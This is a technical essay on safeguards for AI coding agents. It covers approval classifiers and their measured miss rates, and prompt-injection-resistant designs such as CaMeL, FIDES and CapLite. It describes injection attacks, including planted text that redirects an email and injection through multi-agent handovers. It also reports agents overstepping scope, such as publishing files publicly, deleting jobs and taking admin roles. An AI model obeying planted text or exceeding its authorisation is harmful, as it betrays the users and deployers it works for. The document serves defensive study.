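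A classifier also can't account for anything missing from its input. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files that a program can regenerate, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a command the user had requested ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour, and they paired each task with a version whose tool was harmless. When they ran Claude Code with its own classifier design, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They replaced the classifier with their own mechanism, Caper, which runs each command in a copy of the workspace that it can roll back and gives a model a report of the effects. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked the needed command in only 2.0% of the harmless versions.

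The comparison is fair in that both versions used the same models. Those models came from other companies, though, so the 62.7% isn't a miss rate for the product Anthropic sells. Wu and colleagues also designed the tasks around the gap that Caper fills. A hostile tool could still detect the trial environment or delay its harm until a later run.

A probe examines incoming text, such as a web page or a file, before the agent receives it. When Claude Code's probe suspects an injection, it adds a warning to the agent's context but leaves the text in place, so detection helps only if the agent then ignores the planted instruction.

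Approval prompts, command lists and classifiers do not give an if-A-then-P guarantee for the property a deployer cares about, which is that no harmful action runs. For such a guarantee, A would have to include an assumption like "the user understands every command" or "the classifier recognises every harmful action", which assumes the conclusion.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans from 14 August. Newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on nearly every kind of account. Each action the agent proposes goes through these steps:

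1. *Rules.* Claude Code applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It suspends allow rules so broad that they would permit any code to run, such as one for all Python commands. Narrow rules stay in force, so an allowed `npm test` runs without further review.
2. *Routine actions.* Reading files and editing files in the project folder normally need no review, except for edits to protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.
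3. *First classifier stage.* Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions are to err on the side of blocking.
4. *Second classifier stage.* If the first stage flags the action, the classifier examines the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. *Outcome.* An approved action runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

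The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also withholds tool outputs, because an attacker's text would arrive through them. But this means that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether that ID came from a query or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since added some facts back, such as whether a project has unsaved work that a command might destroy.

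Anthropic explains that the classifier's policy prohibits a few actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, whatever the user says. It blocks others unless a listed exception applies or the user describes the exact action. For example, "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history on the server, but an explicit instruction to overwrite the history of a named branch does.

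If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer. In March Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run at that limit, but by November the documentation said that the agent keeps working, so the limit no longer caps how often an unattended agent can try.

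OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer, itself an AI agent, considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. It does receive tool outputs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer considered 720 of them and denied 7. On synthetic tests it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. Adding the remaining categories lowered the injection figure to 90.2%, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues write that people should not treat the system as a guarantee, and they don't expect systems of this kind to become one.

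### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the figures measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

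The second stage can only release actions that the first stage has stopped. It cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, which makes the tool usable, but it also released some harmful actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite its history.

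The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only nine misses in 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed. The interval for the 1,000 synthetic leaks is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those leaks, and real ones may differ. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules, so these figures describe an older version.

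### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic published four further tests when it made auto mode the default. In the largest, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

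The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own files at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. The drop over long sessions is consistent with fatigue, though people who reached fifty prompts may have differed from the others. The study used plainly dangerous commands, so it gives no miss rate for ambiguous actions. A command swapped into an unrelated session may also be unusually easy for a classifier to spot. The study didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless actions.

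The production comparison used sessions from May and June 2026, from customers who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users had their own work at stake, but they also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or written clearer instructions. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they aren't rates for all use.

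The safety organisation Apollo Research then tested the classifier in a two-week pilot, which Anthropic describes as a collaboration without saying who paid. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not been given. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, so it probably makes the new version look better than it is. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure isn't a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

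For the last test, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

This result is good evidence about the Claude models but almost none about auto mode. Attackers succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with auto mode and the other safeguards off, so there was little for the classifier and the probe to catch. There was more for Auto-review to catch, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. Trajectory Labs had prepared the attacks against an older Claude model and connected both products to a browser through its own software, without either company's built-in browser protections. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review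 by the time the results appeared.

Fixed tests like these can mislead, because researchers have repeatedly got past published defences by adapting their attacks to them. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that when a researcher submitted a working attack on auto mode, Anthropic closed the report as merely informative. According to Crosley, the company's position was that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and egress control. Auto mode is therefore a best-effort safeguard when judged by what its maintainer commits to fixing.

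### From a miss rate to the chance of a breach

The earlier calculation for a monitor that is right 99% of the time extends to any miss rate p. Over n independent tries, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Miss rate per try | Where the figure comes from | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Upper bound for no success in 720 independent tries | 1% | 4% | 33% |
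| 4% | Upper bound for no success in 72 scenarios | 12% | 34% | 98% |
| 5.83% | GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 16% | 45% | over 99% |
| 17% | Auto mode on overeager actions, March 2026 | 43% | 84% | over 99% |

The top two rows show how much the bound depends on what counts as an attempt. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, or 0.4% for 720 attempts. But Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If the repeats add no new information, the test has only 72 independent results and the bound is about 4%. The right bound is probably between these two. For ten varied attacks, the corresponding upper bound on the chance that at least one succeeds is between 4% and 34%.

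Repetition also matters when interpreting the 5.83% success rate (42 successes in 720). The successes might be spread thinly across all the scenarios, or they might come from about four scenarios that work almost every time. In the second case, repeating one randomly chosen attack ten times would succeed only about 6% of the time, compared with 45% in the table. But an attacker who found one of the four could reuse it against every customer and almost always succeed. The average rate is the same in both cases, so deployers would need results for each scenario to tell which risk they face.

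The table also shows why auto mode stops after three blocks in a row. At a 17% miss rate, an agent with three independent tries has a 43% chance of getting at least one harmful action through, compared with 84% for ten tries. An unattended run loses this protection because the agent can keep trying.

### When layers multiply

Suppose a probe misses 10% of injections and a classifier misses 10% of the harmful actions that follow. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get through. The correct calculation is

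P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second check's ordinary miss rate applies to attacks that got past the first check only if the two fail independently. If the same subtle attacks get past both, the second check could miss nearly everything the first one missed and would add almost nothing.

Anthropic's tester study has data on one such pair. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. A person and the classifier together would have missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. If the two checks had failed independently, they would have missed about 100. People probably had trouble recognising some of the same dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

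The probe and the classifier in auto mode are more plausibly independent, because Anthropic gave them different inputs. If a planted instruction gets past the probe and the agent follows it, the classifier still receives only the user's messages and the resulting action, not the instruction. An attacker can still choose an action that looks like part of the task.

Checks are not independent at all if they all lack the same fact. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files in a certain range. The answer key counted only deleting the user's own files as authorised, but the user didn't state that limit. The classifiers approved 54% of the unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at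 statistically similar rates, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart.

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. A second classifier would have lacked the rule too. Stronger models didn't solve the problem either. In Claude Code, a stronger model reduced the misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

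Adding a sentence that stated the permitted scope worked much better. On the 132 actions, the classifiers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with this sentence in the request, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so the benefit is probably smaller for real users, who may forget a restriction. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026), who works for a company called Agent Approve, found a similar effect on synthetic actions. All 23 models tested caught a larger share of violations when given written boundaries with examples.

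A sandbox usually fails because of a kernel flaw and a classifier because it misjudges a request, so the two together protect better than two classifiers would. But if the classifier can approve a command to run outside the sandbox, as Claude Code and Codex allow in some configurations, one wrong approval bypasses both layers.

### The case for checks that sometimes fail

The people who build these checks don't claim that the checks stop every attack. They argue that a deployer should compare a classifier with what developers would otherwise do. Few users review every command carefully, and many approve nearly everything or switch the prompts off. OpenAI similarly says of its automatic code reviewer that defences often fail because people find them too impractical to use. By this standard, a classifier that blocks 89% of plainly dangerous commands is a large improvement on people who refuse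 13.6% of them.

The argument is strongest for accidents. An overeager agent doesn't search for actions the classifier would miss, so with a 17% miss rate, the classifier stops about five in six of the overeager actions it examines. If accidents cause most of the harm on a developer's laptop, a deployer who rejects the classifier because it can't stop a determined attacker loses that protection and gains nothing.

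Classifiers also catch harm that a sandbox would permit. Anthropic describes three cases from its own staff. In one, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and delete running training jobs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The agents already had the access to attempt all three, so the deployer could have written rules against them only by foreseeing each case.

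One objection is that people who trust a classifier let the agent do more, which gives the classifier more chances to miss a dangerous action. Anthropic advertises that auto mode allows longer runs and that its business users complete about 25% more proposed code changes. At the rates in the tester study, however, an agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions before the classifier let through as many as the testers did (0.864 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 7.9). Longer runs alone therefore probably don't cancel the benefit for a typical user. For someone who reads every command, the classifier could let through more dangerous actions than they would, as Anthropic acknowledges.

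The case for best-effort checks is much weaker where an attacker can keep trying, or where a single miss would be irreparable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, though its own study suggests that they will review badly if the request comes after fifty others. A classifier might help by making approval requests rare. In OpenAI's sample, only 3 of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user, few enough for someone to read each one properly, although none of these tests measured whether people do.

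## Agent designs that give guarantees against prompt injection

A framework author can assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and design the system so that the model cannot take certain actions, instead of trying to detect when it has been fooled. The guarantee has the same form as a sandbox's. If the code around the model works as designed and the policy is right (A), then planted text cannot cause those actions (P), whoever wrote it and however persuasive it is (T).

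Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the evidence for this pessimism in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants beat all 12 defences.

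### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside. The test-fixing agent meets all three conditions because it works on the company's source code, reads text files inside strangers' packages, and contacts a package registry.

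Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea from theft to other harm. Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things and communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or through some other reliable check.

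| Property removed | What an injection can no longer do | What the user gives up | Meta's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reach the model | The open web, strangers' emails, most outside packages | A coding agent that reads only data from approved authors |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Steal secrets or misuse the user's accounts | Any task that needs those files or accounts | A web research agent whose browser has no saved logins |
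| Changes and outside communication | Act or send data without a person's consent | Unattended work | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |

Removing private data gives the strongest protection against theft, because the agent then has nothing to leak. Removing either of the other two depends on more assumptions, because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's text, and a trusted recipient can pass data on, as the approved server did in the Vercel case.

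An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Willison praised the rule at first, then added a correction because Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as safe. On the laptop, an agent with no access to keys could still add malicious code to the project it is repairing. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

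An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Any injection it read in the first phase is still in its context, so it may sabotage the later work, but it can't send anything out.

Popular agents don't follow such rules by default. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that manage people's files, email and calendars. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, including one designed mainly for security and one that runs inside a protective wrapper.

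### Six patterns for narrower agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose restricting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
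|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own message |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
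| Dual LLM | A *privileged* model plans and uses tools; a *quarantined* model without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the privileged model passes on unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before the model answers | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

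Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might obey an instruction hidden in one of the files and send other files to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a model reads each file separately and can answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the email, but could do the same with a fake invoice.

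Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten imagined products. For the software engineering agent, which is the closest to the agent on the laptop, they list only the dual LLM pattern. An agent that repairs a test has to read the latest error message before choosing its next edit, so it can't commit to all its steps in advance.

### CaMeL and the document for Bob

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. Two years later, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in it and built CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap and the fix with one example request. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

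CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. *Plan.* The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like the one below.
2. *Run.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the notes in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. *Extract.* The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. It has no tools.
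4. *Label.* The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the address counts as coming from the notes.
5. *Check.* Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
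address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

Suppose an attacker plants text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Under the plain dual LLM pattern, the document goes to the attacker, even though the planted text did not affect the privileged model. In CaMeL, the address is still labeled as coming from the notes. A policy that allows email only to trusted addresses, or only to people who may already read the attachment, blocks the last line. CaMeL can then ask the user whether to send the email.

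CaMeL guarantees that outside data cannot add a tool call to the program and that no call can violate the policies, provided the interpreter, tools and policies are correct and the request comes from the user. If the program has branches, outside data can still influence which one runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports the guarantee by proving a noninterference theorem for a formal language that can express such agents.

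Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so it carries the same label as a forged one. Unless the policy already recognises Bob, the user is asked a similar question whether the address is real or forged, and is safe only if they check it. The document's name comes from the notes too, so an attacker could try to swap in another document. A policy that checks only who may read the attachment would let Bob receive the wrong file if he is already allowed to read it, though nothing secret would leak.

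### FIDES and leaks through the agent's choices

CaMeL's model has to write the whole program before it learns anything from the data. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the model decide one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (the people who may read it). Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If one source is open to Alice, Bob and Carol and another to Bob, Carol and Dan, a summary of both is open only to the people on both lists:

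{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the model's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. The main model can also open the variable, but its whole context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

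Some tasks depend on what the data contains. If the user says "create a calendar event if any of my last three emails asks for a meeting", the model has to find out whether any of those emails does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into a single bit. A policy can therefore accept such an answer where it would reject free text.

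FIDES guarantees a form of secrecy that is weaker than noninterference, called *explicit secrecy*. Let g be the effect on stored data of the steps that the agent actually took. For any two possible sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂,

d₁ =ᴸ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

where =ᴸ means that the two agree on everything public. In words, the steps that ran did not copy a secret into a public place. The definition doesn't ask whether a different secret would have led the agent to take different steps. An agent that restarts a public website only when a secret bit is 1 satisfies it, yet anyone watching the site learns the bit.

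Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid public actions after any tool call that might have read a secret, much like the HOLDS SECRET state in Schneider's automaton. Their model also leaves out side channels such as timing and network packet size.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts, with attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages of their results across the four account types.

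| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues highlight that FIDES's task completion rate is 8 points higher than that of a basic agent under the same kind of policy. However, it is 34 points lower than that of an undefended agent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the policy-checked agent doubled to 16 points.

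The zeros also depend on favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a deployer has to choose which fields to mark without knowing where attacks will come from. They also discounted three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo had scored as successful, which they judged to involve blocked actions, actions that the policy allowed or changes to text alone.

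The policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. The labels are the same whether the user's landlord or an attacker wrote the bill, so the policy blocks the payment either way.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) gives the widest recent comparison, covering five defences on 15 openly available models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer. The cost of a run depends largely on the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

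| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules that ordinary code then enforces. If the model writes a rule that is too permissive, the code enforces it and the attack succeeds. In CaMeL, people write the policies and the model writes only the program, so the model's mistakes usually lead to failed tasks rather than successful attacks. With 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a working program, and with one of them 68% did. Of the 20 attacks that got past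 CaMeL, 17 were on a single small model.

Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a design in which the model has no influence over the rules. Fixed code classifies each tool as reading or writing based on its name and description. The model must commit to its writing actions before it reads any outside data. The code then allows each action only if every value that determines whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request. When Xu and colleagues let the model add writing actions after reading, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, because some attackers' goals required only values that the user had mentioned.

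Under these rules, CapLite can't send Bob's document without asking, because his address appears only in the notes. In the benchmark, such questions go unanswered and the task counts as failed, but these cases make up only 8–12% of CapLite's failures. More often, the small model's plan left out a step.

CaMeL's guarantees reduce task completion much more for some models than for others. Under attack, Google's Gemma-4-12B completed 63% of tasks undefended and 56% with CaMeL. The largest model in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fell from 78% to 48%. Stronger commercial models may lose less, although Xu and colleagues found no significant link across the 15 models between capability and how often CaMeL's programs failed. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

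A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model still holds when the model is replaced, whereas test results apply only to the models tested. Attackers almost never fooled the Claude models in Trajectory Labs' tests, even without extra safeguards, so a deployer could reasonably ask whether these designs are worth their drawbacks. But larger models aren't automatically more resistant. Of 929 attacks on undefended Gemma models, 6 succeeded against the smallest and 357 against the largest, probably in part because a more capable model is better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. The guarantee is most valuable for agents that read text from strangers and can do something irreversible, such as transferring money.

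### Checking the whole plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long plan can fail at its last step, after the agent has already changed things. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the first tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of states and transitions, then uses a *model checker* to test every path through the diagram against the policy.

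In one example, a company's security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan contains a path without the approval step, the checker returns that path, and the model uses it to repair the plan.

CaMeLoT can also check rules such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". Schneider showed that a monitor watching one execution can't enforce this kind of rule, but CaMeLoT examines the whole plan. It avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem by accepting only a restricted language and rejecting some safe plans. For instance, it assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, even if the real loop would stop after three. The check covers only the plan, so if the ticket server crashes halfway through, the ticket stays open.

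### When one protected agent instructs another

Companies increasingly split work between several agents, with one directing the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In its demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction, and a notification agent sends the summary.

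The database agent and the coordinator both treat the records as untrusted data, and their plans don't change. But the coordinator puts the summary into its request to the notification agent, which trusts that request as if a user had typed it. The notification agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step to its plan that emails an outsider. CaMeL assumes that an agent's instructions contain only trusted text, but the coordinator's request includes text derived from the untrusted records.

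The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker who targets the handover would succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies, so the figures measure only whether attackers could change the agents' plans. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

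### Sandlock's separate stages

CaMeL's interpreter controls tool calls, but not the programs that a call such as "run the tests" starts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies a similar separation in the operating system, where it covers any program. It uses Landlock and seccomp, so it needs no administrator rights and adds only about five milliseconds to each command's startup time.

The developer divides a task into stages connected by pipes, which carry one program's output to the next, and gives each stage its own permissions. One stage might read a stranger's bug report with no network access, while another uses the network but never receives the report. An injection that takes over the reading stage therefore cannot send data over the network. No single stage has the whole trifecta, although the task as a whole still does.

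Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what it writes into the pipe. A hijacked stage can therefore pass misleading data to the next one, and Wang and Zheng see labels like CaMeL's as a complement to Sandlock. The developer also has to divide the work into stages that keep the three elements apart, because Sandlock enforces the stages but does not check whether they make sense. The guarantee assumes a sound kernel and does not cover side channels. Wang and Zheng confirmed that Sandlock correctly allowed or blocked ten test actions, but they did not run a prompt injection benchmark. Sandlock fails closed on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

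### What planted text can still achieve

An agent that summarises a stranger's document gives the stranger some influence over the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of messages, and its count of attacks leaves out 20 test cases per model in which the attacker's only goal was to get a particular sentence into the agent's answer. If a false summary persuades the developer that a malicious package is safe, the developer may install it themselves without the agent breaking any rule. A framework could mark the summary as based on untrusted text, but the user would still have to judge whether it was true.

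The guarantees also depend on correct policies and labels. The CaMeL paper lists the work of writing and maintaining policies as an important limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud. CapLite avoids most of this work by trusting the tools' names and descriptions, so it would treat a tool called `get_report` as harmless even if the tool also deleted the report.

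When the policy doesn't settle a case, these designs often ask the user. CapLite's guarantee covers values that appear in the request or that the user has confirmed. For confirmed values, the guarantee depends on the user's attention, and Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of the prompts they see. Meta also cautions that a user may confirm a warning blindly. These questions can be easier to answer than a coding agent's because they can point to the one fact in doubt, as in "Send this document to this address, which came from the meeting notes?"

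All of these designs also trust the user's message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that people sometimes paste in text from an attacker's website without noticing what it contains. An honest request can cause harm too. If the user asks the agent to clean up old branches and the privileged model plans to delete them on the server, every value in the plan comes from a trusted source, so a policy that restricts only untrusted data will allow the deletion.

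## How responsibility is divided between framework authors and deployers

Every protection described so far needs work that the framework author can't do alone. Someone who knows the laptop where the agent runs has to choose the addresses on the allowlist, the keys the agent may use and the policy that a design such as CaMeL enforces. If the author leaves these choices to the deployer and the deployer thinks the product already includes them, nobody makes them.

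### The shared-responsibility model

Cloud companies faced this problem earlier. They can't see what customers run on rented computers, and customers can't inspect their buildings. Amazon's *shared-responsibility model* makes each side responsible for what it controls. Amazon handles "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates customers' virtual machines from each other. The customer handles "security in the cloud", which covers its data, accounts and settings.

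The division of responsibility depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual machine from Amazon has to update its operating system, whereas one who rents file storage leaves that to Amazon. In both cases the customer decides who can read the files, and is responsible if they make a folder of medical records public by mistake, because the storage service worked as designed.

In the if-then form of a guarantee, the provider promises property P and the customer has to make some of the assumptions in A true. The same split works for the agent that fixes a failing test:

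| Job | Framework author | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation code | Writes it and repairs reported escapes | Runs it on a system with the features it needs | – |
| Configuration | Chooses the defaults and stops the agent from changing its own settings | Switches the sandbox on and lists the writable folders | Refuses exceptions they don't understand |
| Credentials | Provides a way to keep keys out of the sandbox | Finds the keys on the laptop, hides them and limits what each one permits | Doesn't paste keys into the task |
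| Network rules | Enforces the allowlist on every route and states what the filter can't detect | Chooses the approved hosts | Approves new hosts only if the task needs them |
| Updates | Publishes fixes and names the affected versions | Installs them promptly | – |
| Review of results | Shows every change, including files that other programs will run | Requires a review before changes reach shared code | Reads the changes before running them |

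Security work can go undone even when everyone is conscientious, because one party lacks information that another has. For example, a developer who carefully reads Git's list of changes can still miss hooks that an agent altered in Docker's direct mode. Updates can also involve a third party. The makers of e2b and arrakis were slow to adopt new versions of microVM monitors that other people develop.

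Google promotes a variant called "shared fate", in which the provider also supplies safe defaults and ready-made configurations. This responds to a common complaint that the original model leaves customers with responsibilities without making them easier to meet.

### Security policies and what counts as a vulnerability

An open-source project usually has no contract with its users, so its security policy may be the only record of how responsibility is divided between them and the maintainers. Like Microsoft's servicing criteria, the policy sets that division by defining which reports the maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities.

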